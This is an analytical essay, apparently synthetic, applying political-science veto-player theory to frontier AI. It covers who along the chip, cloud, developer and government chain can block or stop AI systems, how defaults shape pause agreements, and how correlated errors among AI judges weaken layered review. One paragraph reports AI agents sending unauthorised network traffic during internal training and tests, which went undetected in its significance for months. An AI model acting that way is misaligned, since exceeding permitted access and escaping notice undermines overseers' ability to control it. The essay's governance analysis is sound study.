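# Veto players and frontier AI: whether many blockers restrain power or favour whoever runs the systems

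## Who can block a frontier AI system

Veto-player theory in political science explains why some governments change their laws easily and others barely at all. It starts with whose agreement a change needs, which now matters for frontier AI too. Building and running one of the most capable AI systems takes the cooperation of chip makers, data-centre owners, a developer and its staff and, increasingly, governments, and many of these could refuse. People disagree about whether having so many potential blockers is good. They might keep any one group from using AI to dominate everybody else, but the would-be overseers among them might also block one another while whoever runs the systems carries on.

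The definitions here follow the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Frontier AI is general-purpose AI at least as capable as today's most advanced systems. Weights are the numbers inside an AI model that set how strongly its parts connect, and they largely determine what the model produces. Training means repeatedly adjusting those weights using examples. Deployment means putting the finished system to use, either inside the company that made it or with outside customers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model.

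### From chip to customer

A frontier system starts with a chip design, and the leading designer is Nvidia. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, puts Nvidia's share of AI accelerators (the processors that train and run models) at 86% in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, also lists alternatives from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei in its *AI Chip Sales* database, and expected Google to start selling its own chips to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026.

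Nvidia relies on other companies to make what it designs. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) follows one accelerator through its supply chain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may fabricate the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the memory, a packaging step joins the memory to the processor, and a contractor such as Hon Hai or Wistron assembles the final machine. TSMC in turn relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

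TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers chips of every kind, so it understates TSMC's hold on AI chips. The company does roughly 90% of advanced packaging, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states could verify AI agreements, reports no current alternative at comparable scale or yield.

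Firms in this position can ration scarce capacity or turn customers away, and governments can restrict exports, as *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out. A refusal by ASML or TSMC would be the hardest to get round. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that entry barriers are high and that ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. But a refusal would take effect slowly, because AI chips generally last several years. Data centres that already have them would keep running, and the refusal would affect the next generation of systems.

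Data centre owners can also block a frontier AI system. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Many developers rent from them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, with OpenAI relying mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon. Whoever physically holds the chips can keep others from using them, most crudely by disconnecting the network or the power, which would immediately halt a training run or take a working system offline.

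A developer that rents computing power and needs to move has a fair amount available elsewhere. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that all the best-resourced developers together probably used under half. But much of the rest is presumably in use by others, and the leading developers' share may grow a good deal within a few years. Building a new site costs up to several billion dollars and requires permits and a power supply, so local authorities and electricity companies could also block the move.

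A list of the steps in building and running an AI system can overstate the number of separate blockers, because one company may control several steps. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) maps 25 leading companies and shows Google's parent, Alphabet, as a chip designer, cloud provider and AI developer, but Anthropic only as a developer. Google's AI researchers presumably work mostly on Google's own machines, so no outside cloud provider can cut them off. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning computing power too. Each purchase would make them less dependent on a cloud provider's consent.

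The developer runs the training. The first stage uses the most computing, running for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of processors. A later stage, which refines the model for particular uses, takes less computing but a great deal of skilled labour. Management can cancel a training run, and staff can refuse to work on it. A company can usually replace one researcher but would struggle to replace a whole team at short notice.

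The developer can then use the model internally, before anyone outside has seen it. This step has the fewest blockers, because it needs no customer and often no regulator's approval. Bengio and colleagues observe that outsiders know particularly little about systems that companies use only internally. A cloud host could still cut off the developer's computing power, but it would first need to know of a reason to.

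More parties become involved when a developer releases a system. According to *Who Governs the Machine?* (Fried, 2026), a June 2026 executive order requires American developers to give the federal government access to their newest models before public deployment. This access does not give the government a right to refuse deployment, although an export-control order that same month led Anthropic to switch off two models for all users. A developer can later withdraw a model if it keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, but nobody can recall the copies once the weights have been published for download.

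The last potential blocker in the chain is the customer, such as a bank, a hospital or an army. A customer that declines to use the system usually stops only its own use of it. A developer can also refuse to serve a customer. Where that customer is a government, Fried asks whether a private corporation should hold "a de facto veto over state action".

| Step | Who must cooperate | What they can withhold | How quickly someone could replace them (rough judgement) |
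|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Machines for printing advanced chips | Many years; no other maker |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC, for nearly all advanced AI chips | New processors | Years |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | High-bandwidth memory | Sooner, if the other two have spare capacity |
| Chip design | Nvidia; also Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | The newest designs and their software | Months to years; developers must adapt their code |
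| Cloud capacity | Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle, CoreWeave | Access to running machines | Weeks to months, if another host has room |
| Training | The developer's managers and staff | Approval, skilled labour | Days for one person, far longer for a team |
| Internal use | The developer; its host, if it rents | Approval, computing power | Outsiders rarely get a say |
| Release | The developer; in some cases a government | Public access to the model | No substitute for that model; rival models exist |
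| Use | The customer | Its own business | Quickly; other customers exist |

### Veto players and people with influence

A veto player is a person or institution that must agree before a change can happen. In the United States, a bill must pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate, so the Senate can block a bill however large its majority in the House. A newspaper or big donor may persuade senators, and may influence a particular vote more than any single senator does, but neither has a veto, because Congress can still pass the bill over their objections.

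The idea of veto players lets political scientists compare very different governments. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis gives the example of the United States, with a president, two chambers and two weak parties, and Denmark, with one chamber and many strong parties. He compares them by which actors can veto a policy and how far apart those actors' positions are, because the old labels (presidential, parliamentary, two-party, multiparty) give no common scale. Having more veto players, or veto players whose positions are further apart, makes it harder to move far from the status quo, which is whatever continues if nobody reaches an agreement.

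By that strict standard, the AI supply chain has fewer veto players than a reader might infer from the table. ASML comes close, because for now nobody can make the most advanced chips without its machines. A cloud company does not qualify if its customer can rent from a competitor, even though its refusal might delay the customer by months. Both are blockers, a looser term for anyone who can stop or delay a system in practice. An outside safety tester who can only publish a damning report is neither a veto player nor a blocker, but does have influence, as the newspaper does.

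### Running a system and being able to stop it

The operator is whoever runs an AI system from day to day and can act without a new decision by anyone else. This is usually the developer, but it can be a customer with its own copy of the weights. The operator only has to let the system continue, while anyone else who would stop it has to notice a problem, decide to act and have the means.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop belong to different parties, with no structure connecting them. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, independent evaluators can examine and warn, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. The paper also distinguishes technical control, meaning whether anyone could halt the system, from institutional control, meaning whether identifiable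 people have the information, authority, independence and time to order a halt.

Even people inside the company running an AI system can notice a problem well before they understand it. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI saw some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in the company's internal training and tests, but they did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. This is only one case, but the delay occurred even though the engineers worked for the operator and had full access. An outside overseer would start with less information and might then have to persuade several other overseers.

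### Two rival expectations

Having many blockers may restrain power. A group that wanted to seize control of a country with AI would need chips, somewhere to run them, skilled staff and governments willing to look away. It would have to win over or get round every one of these, so a single firm refusal could stop it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines chips with built-in rules that several parties would have to approve. It raises the possibility that letting any one of those parties halt the whole industry is desirable, since AI development could then go ahead only with the consent of all major stakeholders. But the paper doubts that major states would tolerate being locked out of frontier research indefinitely, so the arrangement might not last.

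The opposite expectation is that deadlock among many blockers favours the operator. If many actors must agree before anyone can restrain the operator, it has more freedom when they disagree. This expectation also draws on veto-player theory. Tsebelis argues that courts and bureaucracies are more independent where policy is stable, because politicians who cannot agree on a new law cannot easily overrule the officials who apply the old one. An AI operator with divided overseers might have the same latitude, with far more capable tools than a civil service has.

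*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that responsibility for the military use of AI research is split among researchers, universities, funders and procurement offices, so nobody has both the authority and the duty to stop a harmful use. In its illustrative model, the enforceable share of responsibility is α^(n−1)/n, where n is the number of actors in the chain and α is the chance, per actor, that coordination holds. With the default α of 0.95, a chain of six actors leaves about 13%. Sahoo and colleagues chose these numbers, and the model sets the share to 100% once a binding veto exists, so it illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. The paper recommends more vetoes, provided they are binding.

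Both expectations accept that many blockers make change difficult, but they differ on what happens in the meantime. The same blockers can restrain a developer at one step and protect it at another. A developer without chips cannot build its system until its suppliers agree. Once it has a trained model and its own machines, it needs no new permission and can keep running the system while its overseers disagree.

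Few works apply veto-player theory directly to AI. One of the earliest is an appendix to Belfield (2020), *Activism by the AI Community*, which treats the American debate over military AI as a game among employees, managers and the government, all of whom must agree before the status quo changes. Belfield credits the AI community's successes partly to its coherence and partly to the distance between the three groups' positions. Employees do not fit the theory neatly, because their agreement is strictly necessary only while the company cannot hire others to do the work. Because so little has been written on AI itself, most of the evidence has to come from formal models, tests of the theory on states and in laboratory experiments, and the recorded cases since 2018 in which somebody tried to block an AI system or its use.

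## The basic model: number, distance and order of proposal

The political scientist George Tsebelis first set out the theory in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995) as three propositions, about the number of veto players, the distance between them and how united each is internally. He later added the question of who makes the proposal.

### Institutional and partisan veto players

Tsebelis uses the term institutional veto players for those that get their power from a constitution, such as the American president, House and Senate. Parties in a governing coalition are partisan veto players. No constitution gives a junior coalition party the right to stop a bill, but the party can leave and bring down the government, so its partners seldom pass laws it opposes.

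A partisan veto is less strict than an institutional one. The law changes when every institutional player agrees, but a deal among coalition parties can still fail if their own members of parliament rebel, and a party's partners can sometimes find the votes to pass a law without it. Tsebelis generally counts coalition parties as veto players anyway. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) allows an exception for a party that dislikes a policy but does not want a crisis over it, provided the others can pass the policy without its votes.

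Most blockers in the AI supply chain are more like coalition parties than like the Senate, because the other players can often bypass them, though with some loss.

Who has a veto can also depend on the route a proposal takes. When France's President Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances from a right-wing government, the government passed the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. In Germany, only about 55% of legislation needs the upper house's consent, and *Institutions and Reform Policy* (Merkel 2003) describes how governments split bills so that the upper house votes on as little as possible.

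### A worked example

In this illustrative example, policies on the military use of a particular AI model lie on a line from 0, meaning no use, to 10, meaning unrestricted use. A developer, a cloud host and a government must all agree to any change. The policy each player would like most is its ideal point, which is 2 for the developer, 5 for the host and 9 for the government. Of any two policies, each player prefers the one closer to its ideal point.

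Suppose the armed forces do not use the model at all, so the status quo is 0. The developer will accept anything closer to 2 than 0 is, which means anything between 0 and 4. (At exactly 4 it would be indifferent.) The host will accept anything between 0 and 10, and the government anything above 0. All three therefore prefer any point between 0 and 4 to the status quo, and this open interval is the winset. For a status quo q and ideal points xᵢ, the general definition is:

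W(q) = {x : |x − xᵢ| < |q − xᵢ| for every veto player i}

Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure how easily policy can change. A large winset offers more alternatives, so one of them is more likely to also fit a budget or some other outside constraint. A small winset allows only small changes, and the players may not bother with a small change if making it takes any money or effort. He defines policy stability as the difficulty of moving far from the status quo.

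The cloud host's veto has no effect here. The host's ideal point lies between the developer's and the government's, so it will accept any change that both of them accept, wherever the status quo is. Tsebelis calls this absorption. The government's veto also has no effect when the status quo is 0, but only because the government's ideal point is so far above 0. If military use were already unrestricted, at 10, the government would be the hardest to satisfy and would accept only points between 8 and 10.

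Absorption also works when policy has several dimensions, such as the kind of military use and the amount of human supervision. A player is then absorbed if its ideal point lies inside the shape that the other players' ideal points enclose. Tsebelis proves this by contradiction. Suppose the others all prefer some point X to the status quo but the enclosed player does not. A line halfway between X and the status quo, at right angles to the line joining them, would then have the others' ideal points on X's side and the enclosed player's on the other side or on the line itself. But a point enclosed by points that are all on one side of a line must be on that side too, so no such X exists.

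Suppose the staff also have a veto, as in Belfield's model of employees, managers and government, and their ideal point is 1. They will accept only points between 0 and 2, so the winset shrinks by half. Tsebelis's first proposition is that adding a veto player either shrinks the winset or leaves it unchanged, because a change must still satisfy everyone it had to satisfy before.

If the status quo is 3, nothing can change, even without the staff, because the developer wants less military use and the other two want more. Nor can anything change if the status quo is at any other point from 2 to 9. This range is the unanimity core, the set of policies that the players cannot all agree to replace. With the staff included, the core runs from 1 to 9.

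Tsebelis's second proposition, on distance, is that the winset shrinks or stays the same as two veto players move apart along the same line. If the government's ideal point were 4 instead of 9, the core for the original three players would run only from 2 to 5. The cloud host would then be at the outer end of the range, so its veto would matter again.

| Status quo | Who must agree | Winset | Developer would propose | Government would propose |
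|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer (2), host (5), government (9) | 0 to 4 | 2 | Just under 4 |
| 0 | The same three and the staff (1) | 0 to 2 | Just under 2 | Just under 2 |
| 3 | Developer, host, government | Empty | Nothing can pass | Nothing can pass |
| 8 | Developer, host, government | Empty | Nothing can pass | Nothing can pass |
| 10 | Developer, host, government | 8 to 10 | Just over 8 | 9 |

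The number of blockers is therefore a poor guide to how much they restrain power. Ten more cloud hosts with ideal points between 3 and 8 would add no restraint, while one staff committee at 1 would halve the winset. Tsebelis also notes that many veto players with very different aims guarantee stability, but having few does not guarantee change, since a lone ruler who likes the status quo will keep it.

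### Who makes the proposal

Any point in the winset could pass. Which one does depends on the agenda setter, the veto player who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the rest. With the status quo at 0, the developer would offer its own ideal point, 2, and the others would accept because 2 is better for them than 0. The government or the cloud host would instead offer just under 4, the most the developer will tolerate. So the host would influence the outcome if it made the offer, even though its veto has no effect.

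Once the staff have a veto, the developer and the government would both offer just under 2. Tsebelis concludes more generally that proposal power matters less as policy becomes more stable, because the agenda setter has fewer acceptable outcomes to choose from. When the winset is empty, it makes no difference who proposes.

He therefore argues that Congress has more power over legislation than the president, even though the American system is called presidential, because Congress writes the bills and the president can only sign or veto them. The earliest statement he found of this point is in Livy's history of Rome. The tribunes of the plebs could block decisions, but the other party held executive power, which left the tribunes with "only the right of protesting by their veto".

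In dealings over AI, the agenda setter may be whoever drafts the terms of use. If a developer publishes standard terms that customers can only accept or reject, the developer has this advantage. A large government buyer might instead draft the contract itself. In the example, with the status quo at 0 and no staff veto, letting the government draft the contract would nearly double the amount of military use.

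### Players made up of many people

Tsebelis's third proposition concerns groups, such as parliaments, parties and company boards. When the policy options lie on a single line, a group with an odd number of members that decides by simple majority behaves like its middle member. This no longer holds with two or more dimensions, because different majorities can support different changes.

To deal with this, Tsebelis borrows the yolk from the mathematics of voting. In two dimensions, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line with at least half of the members on each side, counting those on the line itself. If its radius is r and the status quo lies at a distance d from its centre, then every change that a majority would accept lies within d + 2r of the centre. A single person's yolk has a radius of zero. A group with scattered opinions tends to have a larger yolk than a like-minded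 group, so it may accept changes that the like-minded group would refuse. Tsebelis concludes that internal cohesion makes policy more stable.

Tsebelis later showed that the effect reverses when the group needs more than a simple majority. Suppose the developer has a board of five, with ideal points at 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the status quo is 0. Under simple majority the board accepts anything below 4, just as a single person at 2 would. If four of the five must agree, it accepts only points below 2, because one of the members at 1 has to agree. A board with all five members at 2 would accept anything below 4 under either rule. Abstentions can have the same effect as a higher threshold. If a proposal in the European Parliament needs a majority of all members and a third of them are absent, it needs the votes of three-quarters of those present.

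### What counts as the status quo

With the status quo at 0, the developer's veto keeps military use below 4. If the status quo is 8 instead, and the preferences and the rule stay the same, the veto gives the developer nothing because the government can block any reduction. A veto is useful to those who like the status quo, because it protects whatever is already in place.

Tsebelis takes no side on whether policy stability is good. He thinks quick change is better when a small minority controls the government, as in apartheid South Africa, and that stability is better once a country has established civil rights. He also expects multiple veto players to preserve whatever level of deficit a country is used to, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland. Many economists had instead linked them to high deficits.

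"Status quo" is also a slightly inaccurate term for the outcome if the players do not agree, and Tsebelis concedes that "default solution" would be more exact. The default is usually the existing policy, but a contract can set a different one. Suppose military use is now at 3. If the contract renews automatically, the default is 3 and nothing can change. If it expires unless all three players sign a new one, the default is 0, and anything between 0 and 4 can pass. The developer could then cut military use to 2, or the government could raise it to nearly 4, depending on who makes the offer.

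The default matters even more for a pause in AI development. On a different line, 0 is a complete halt to frontier training and 10 is training without limits. Three governments have ideal points at 4, 6 and 9.5, and any agreement must be unanimous. At present training goes on unless they agree to limit it, so the default is 10. The government at 9.5 will accept only points between 9 and 10, so the other two can get only a slight limit, although both want a substantial one. If training instead stopped unless all three approved it, the default would be 0, the winset would run from 0 to 8, and the most permissive government would have to settle for less than 8.

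A veto over deploying a model protects restraint because the model stays unused until everyone agrees to deploy it, but a veto over a pause protects continued development because work goes on until everyone agrees to stop. Much of the disagreement over whether many blockers restrain AI developers arises because people assume different defaults. Supporters of more vetoes usually picture a developer that needs approval before it can act, while critics picture overseers who have to agree before they can stop one.

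The model also treats "training without limits" as a fixed point on the line, but the systems trained under that policy keep getting more capable. After two years of deadlock over a pause, the policy would still be at 10, but the systems would be more capable and the players' ideal points might well have moved in either direction.

Who must agree may also vary with the direction of the change. Raising military use from 0 takes the developer's consent. The developer might be able to lower it from 8 without anyone else's consent if it runs the model on its own machines and can switch off access, but it would need the armed forces' consent if they have their own copy of the weights. The standard model has one list of veto players for every change, so anyone applying it to AI would need separate lists for starting and stopping.

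People who value stability for its own sake can find support in the same theory. Michael Munger, who reviewed the 2002 book for the Independent Institute, recalls the *liberum veto* of seventeenth-century Poland, which let a nobleman end a session of parliament and void everything it had done. Most people now blame the veto for a weak government that led to the country's downfall. Munger is less sure, because he thinks there may be worse things than a weak government. His argument is strongest where the government is the most likely source of danger, and would be weaker if the danger came from a private company that the government was too divided to control.

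### Identifying the players and what they want

Ganghof's *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (2003) is the most thorough early critique. He accepts that veto power matters, and thinks this too obvious to need much proof, but he objects that veto player explanations are too easy to construct after the fact. A researcher who can freely choose whom to count as a veto player, and what preferences to assign them, will nearly always find an explanation that fits.

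British pension reform is one of his examples. Britain's government normally has a single veto player, the governing party, yet it made significant concessions on its original plan. One scholar explained this by splitting the British executive into several separate players. That may be right, but the government might equally have learned that its plan would cost more money or lose more votes than it had expected. Researchers may be tempted to explain AI companies' decisions in the same way. If a developer abandons a product, they can always attribute the decision to a safety team with a veto.

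Tsebelis answers by fixing the counting rules in advance. The analyst lists the institutional players, replaces a chamber with its governing parties where the majority is stable, and then removes any player whom the others absorb. This works fairly well for comparing many parliaments. For case studies he gives looser advice, which Merkel quotes, that "one must identify all the relevant veto players", including courts, central banks, the military and powerful interest groups where they matter. AI suppliers and developers would fall under this looser advice, so a study of them remains largely open to Ganghof's complaint.

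Preferences are even harder to establish. Ganghof distinguishes the outcomes actors want from the policies they favour to achieve them. A shock can change which policies they favour without changing the outcomes they want. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, left-wing governments in Australia and New Zealand made large cuts too, although neither generally favoured lower taxes for the rich. Tsebelis attributed the size of the cuts to the small number of veto players in those countries. Ganghof thinks finance ministers and potential domestic blockers had changed their minds about which tax rates would work. He also points out that Australia in fact had an additional veto player, its Senate.

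This distinction also weakens the absorption rule. German judges and politicians both support the principle of taxing different kinds of income equally. Politicians must balance it against budgets and elections, so they nearly always favour unequal taxes, while the constitutional court must give a legally defensible answer. In practice the court became a crucial veto player on tax, although the shared principle alone would suggest that the parties absorb it. A developer and a defence ministry may likewise both say that they want safe AI and still disagree strongly about what the ministry may do with it.

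Ganghof doubts that tests of the theory could refute it. Researchers usually measure parties' positions with experts' scores on a general left-right scale. These scores may be a poor guide to the parties' positions on a particular law, so researchers could blame them if a prediction failed. He suggests treating the theory as a coherent framework that yields testable claims only when combined with assumptions about what the players want. Tsebelis defends the theory on the grounds that the evidence comes from many countries and subjects, and that predicting stability takes less information than predicting an exact outcome. This defence is fair for governments with long legislative records, but Ganghof's reading seems safer for AI companies, since a published usage policy may be a bargaining position as much as a statement of what the company wants.

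Ganghof also objects to treating every veto as equivalent. An opposition party that controls an upper house has a reason to make the government look incompetent. The small parties that have often held the balance of power in Australia's Senate have almost no chance of entering government, and they worry about seeming obstructive. Both can block a bill, but they are likely to use their vetoes differently.

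### Why veto players do not use their power

König and Junge (2009), in *Why Don’t Veto Players Use Their Power?*, found that European Union member states voted No far less often than their preferences would predict. The study covered 48 contested proposals from the European Commission. A spatial model based on each state's position and how much it cared about each issue predicted 176 No votes, but the states cast only 14 out of 719 votes. On the proposals that required unanimity, where a single No would have been a veto, the model predicted 47 No votes and there were none.

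König and Junge offer two explanations. The Commission tends to propose changes that most states want in some form, so many hopeless proposals never reach a vote. States also trade support, with one accepting a measure it dislikes in return for help on another. To test the second explanation, they combined proposals at random within the same policy area or period and calculated how many states would gain from the whole package. Predicted support rose quickly once a few proposals were linked. Such trades could therefore account for the missing vetoes, though König and Junge did not observe the trades themselves.

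The filtering explanation fits Tsebelis's model. In the worked example, a government that knows the developer's position would offer just under 4, and the developer would accept. A historian who found no refusals might conclude that the developer had no power, even though its veto had kept military use below half of what the government wanted. Records of public refusals in AI probably understate how much vetoes matter, because some proposals that would be vetoed are never made.

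Players may also refuse a change that would benefit them. In Denmark in 1983, the anti-tax Progress Party pulled out of a budget deal and brought about new elections, even though many of the government's proposals were better for it than the existing high taxes. Ganghof and Bräuninger, in *Government Status and Legislative Behaviour*, explain such cases by adding parties' concern for votes and office to the model. A player now accepts a proposal x only if:

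|x − xᵢ| < ρᵢ |q − xᵢ|

They call ρᵢ the sacrifice ratio. When it equals 1, the formula is the same as Tsebelis's. Below 1, the player demands a substantial gain before it will agree, and above 1, it will accept some losses to get something done. They expect governing parties to have the highest ratios and opposition parties the lowest, and their comparisons of Denmark with Finland and of Germany with Australia support this.

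In the worked example with the status quo at 0, a developer that feared for its reputation might have a ratio of 0.5. It would then accept only points between 1 and 3, so the most the government could get would be just under 3. A developer desperate for government business might have a ratio of 1.5 and accept anything up to 5, including points it likes less than no military use. Tsebelis would reply that a player's ideal point already takes account of such motives. That keeps the model simple, but the model then cannot explain why a party would turn down a policy closer to its ideal than the status quo.

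### Firms, contracts and payments

Tsebelis excludes payments between players. In a note to the 2002 book, Tsebelis accepts that a player might give way on one issue in return for a promise about another, but says that including such deals would make almost any outcome acceptable and rule out systematic analysis. This simplification is reasonable for a legislature but much bigger for companies, which routinely pay one another to cooperate.

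In his review for the Independent Institute, Munger argues that a veto is a kind of property right, like an owner's right to refuse to sell a house. It has a value, and its holder can trade it. He also complains that the book gives no credit to the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, who had already shown in the 1970s how an agenda setter's power depends on the default, which they called the "reversion point".

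Payments change the worked example a great deal. Suppose the status quo is at 3, where no move was possible before, and each step along the line is worth the same amount of money to all three players. Moving to 5 costs the developer the value of 2 steps and gains the host and the government 2 each. If the host and the government paid the developer 3 between them, everyone would be better off. The three players' total benefit is largest at 5, so bargaining should end there if it costs nothing. That is also the ideal point of the cloud host, whose veto made no difference in the original model. If each step is instead worth three times as much to the government as to either company, the total is largest at 9, and the government can afford to pay the companies to accept that point.

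A corporate veto may therefore restrain a rich customer much less than the basic model implies. A senator cannot lawfully sell a vote, but a cloud host can legitimately agree to a use it dislikes if it is paid enough. Anyone who wanted less military use could also pay for that, if they had the money.

Contracts also fit the model poorly, because the parties consent in advance. A host that has signed a five-year agreement may owe damages if it withdraws, so its veto is strongest before it signs and when the agreement comes up for renewal. In between, service continues by default. A clause that forbids certain uses keeps a restraint in place after the host can no longer easily refuse.

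The assumption of fixed ideal points is doubtful for firms too. A developer that wants military use to stay at 2 might agree to 6 if it expects a competitor to accept 6 and take the contract.

The model takes the list of veto players as given, although the players often try to change it. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied 21 advanced democracies from 1955 to 2015. They found that governments were more likely to form from parties that already controlled a restrictive veto institution, such as a powerful upper house. Where governments did not consistently control such an institution, it was more likely to be weakened or abolished. An AI developer that buys its own data centres similarly weakens or removes its cloud host's veto.

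## When a refusal can be bypassed, and when it holds up everything

The basic model assumes that nothing changes without every player's agreement and that every player knows what it prefers, but neither assumption always holds for AI. A developer can often replace a supplier that refuses, and people judging whether a system is safe will sometimes get it wrong. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) shows how such mistakes add up under different arrangements of approvers.

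### Approval in series and in parallel

Sah and Stiglitz borrow their terms from electrical circuits. Approvals are in series when a project needs every one of them, just as current in a single wire has to get past every switch. They are in parallel when any one is enough, as when current can take another wire if one is switched off. A hierarchy, as they use the word, puts approvers in series, with a lower bureau forwarding the projects it approves to a higher one. A polyarchy puts them in parallel, so a project that one firm turns down can go to another.

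If each of n approvers independently passes a project with probability p, the project's chance of going ahead is:

In series: pⁿ

In parallel: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose five people independently review proposed uses of an AI system, and each passes a good project with probability 0.9 and a harmful one with probability 0.5. If all five must approve a project (in series), only 3% of harmful projects pass (0.5⁵), but only 59% of good ones do (0.9⁵). If one approval is enough (in parallel), almost all good projects pass, but so do 97% of harmful ones (1 − 0.5⁵).

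With two reviewers, the arrangement matters only when they disagree, because parallel approval then lets the project through and series approval stops it. Sah and Stiglitz therefore look at which kinds of projects are disputed. At the probabilities above, the reviewers would disagree on 50% of harmful projects but only 18% of good ones, so series approval is better if both kinds are equally common and have equal stakes. Parallel approval would be better if reviewers were more likely to reject a good project than to pass a harmful one.

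*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) considers rules in between, where a project goes ahead once k of n approvers agree. Needing four of the five reviewers would pass 19% of harmful projects and 92% of good ones. With equal numbers of each kind, needing all five is better than needing four only if a harmful project does more than about twice as much harm as a good one does good. With ten reviewers, unanimity is better than nine out of ten only if the harm is more than about 40 times the benefit, because ten chances to refuse stop so many good projects. Sah and Stiglitz find that the best number of approvals generally rises more slowly than the size of the group. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, likewise finds that purely series or purely parallel approval is usually not the best rule. Someone worried about an AI catastrophe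 could still reasonably want unanimity, since the harm might be far more than 40 times the benefit.

These figures assume that each reviewer's standards are fixed, but standards may depend on how reviewers are arranged. Sah and Stiglitz show that approvers in parallel should be stricter than approvers in series. An approver in parallel knows that nobody will recheck what it passes, and that some of the projects reaching it have already been rejected elsewhere. An approver in series can be more lenient because others will also check the project. If all five reviewers in series relaxed enough to pass 70% of harmful projects, 17% would get past all of them instead of 3%.

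It is less clear that competing AI companies would become stricter, because the model assumes that a firm bears the loss on any bad project it accepts. An AI company that accepts a dangerous customer keeps the revenue, while much of the harm may fall on other people.

### Which refusals amount to a veto

Competing cloud companies are in parallel, because a project refused by one can go to another. Competing developers are also in parallel for a customer who just wants a capable model. ASML is in series with any project that needs new advanced chips, because the project can't go around it. Most projects need both the sole supplier and any one of the hosts. If a sole supplier and five hosts each have an independent 50% chance of approving a harmful project, it goes ahead 48% of the time. If the hosts approved everything, it would go ahead 50% of the time.

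This suggests a test for whether an actor has a veto. Suppose it refused and everyone else behaved as they otherwise would. If the project could get the same thing from somebody else, the actor has no veto in the strict sense, however large it is. A competitor is not a substitute if its data centres are full, or if it would take two years to build a new site and the project cannot wait that long.

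A replaceable host still has some bargaining power, limited by the cost of replacing it. If moving elsewhere would cost a developer $50 million, the host can press for conditions that cost the developer up to that amount. Beyond that, the developer would do better to leave. A true veto player, by contrast, can demand anything up to the value of the whole project.

Suppliers in parallel can also block a project together. If all five hosts followed a common rule, they would act as one veto player. A law could have the same effect by requiring a government licence for every host's largest customers, which would put the government in series with all the hosts.

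Whether an actor passes the test can change from one step to the next. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are much easier to share than chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A handful of companies might therefore be able to stop a training run together, but if the weights got out, thousands of organisations could run the finished model, and only one would have to be willing for the others' refusals to be bypassed.

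Substitutes also become more common over time. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability level by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At a factor of ten, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 100 in three years. By then the leading developers would presumably be training much more capable models, so a large chip supplier might keep its veto over the newest systems but lose it over systems as capable as today's.

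### When approvers make the same mistakes

The calculations above assume that approvers judge independently. Approvers who rely on the same safety tests, or who ask similar AI models for advice, may all miss the same problem.

There is good evidence on the AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

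n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

Using better models does not obviously help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance, and the more accurate models had more similar errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an equivalent figure of 87% on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of those questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

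Kim and colleagues also simulated parallel approval. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen AI model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. An applicant needed only one firm to say yes. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have been rejected by every firm (0.75²⁰), but about 20% were.

A simple model of correlation supposes that the five reviewers all share a single judgement with probability c and otherwise judge independently. The correlation between any two reviewers is then c, and a project's chance of passing in series is cp + (1 − c)p⁵. The table uses Kohli's figure of 0.39 for c.

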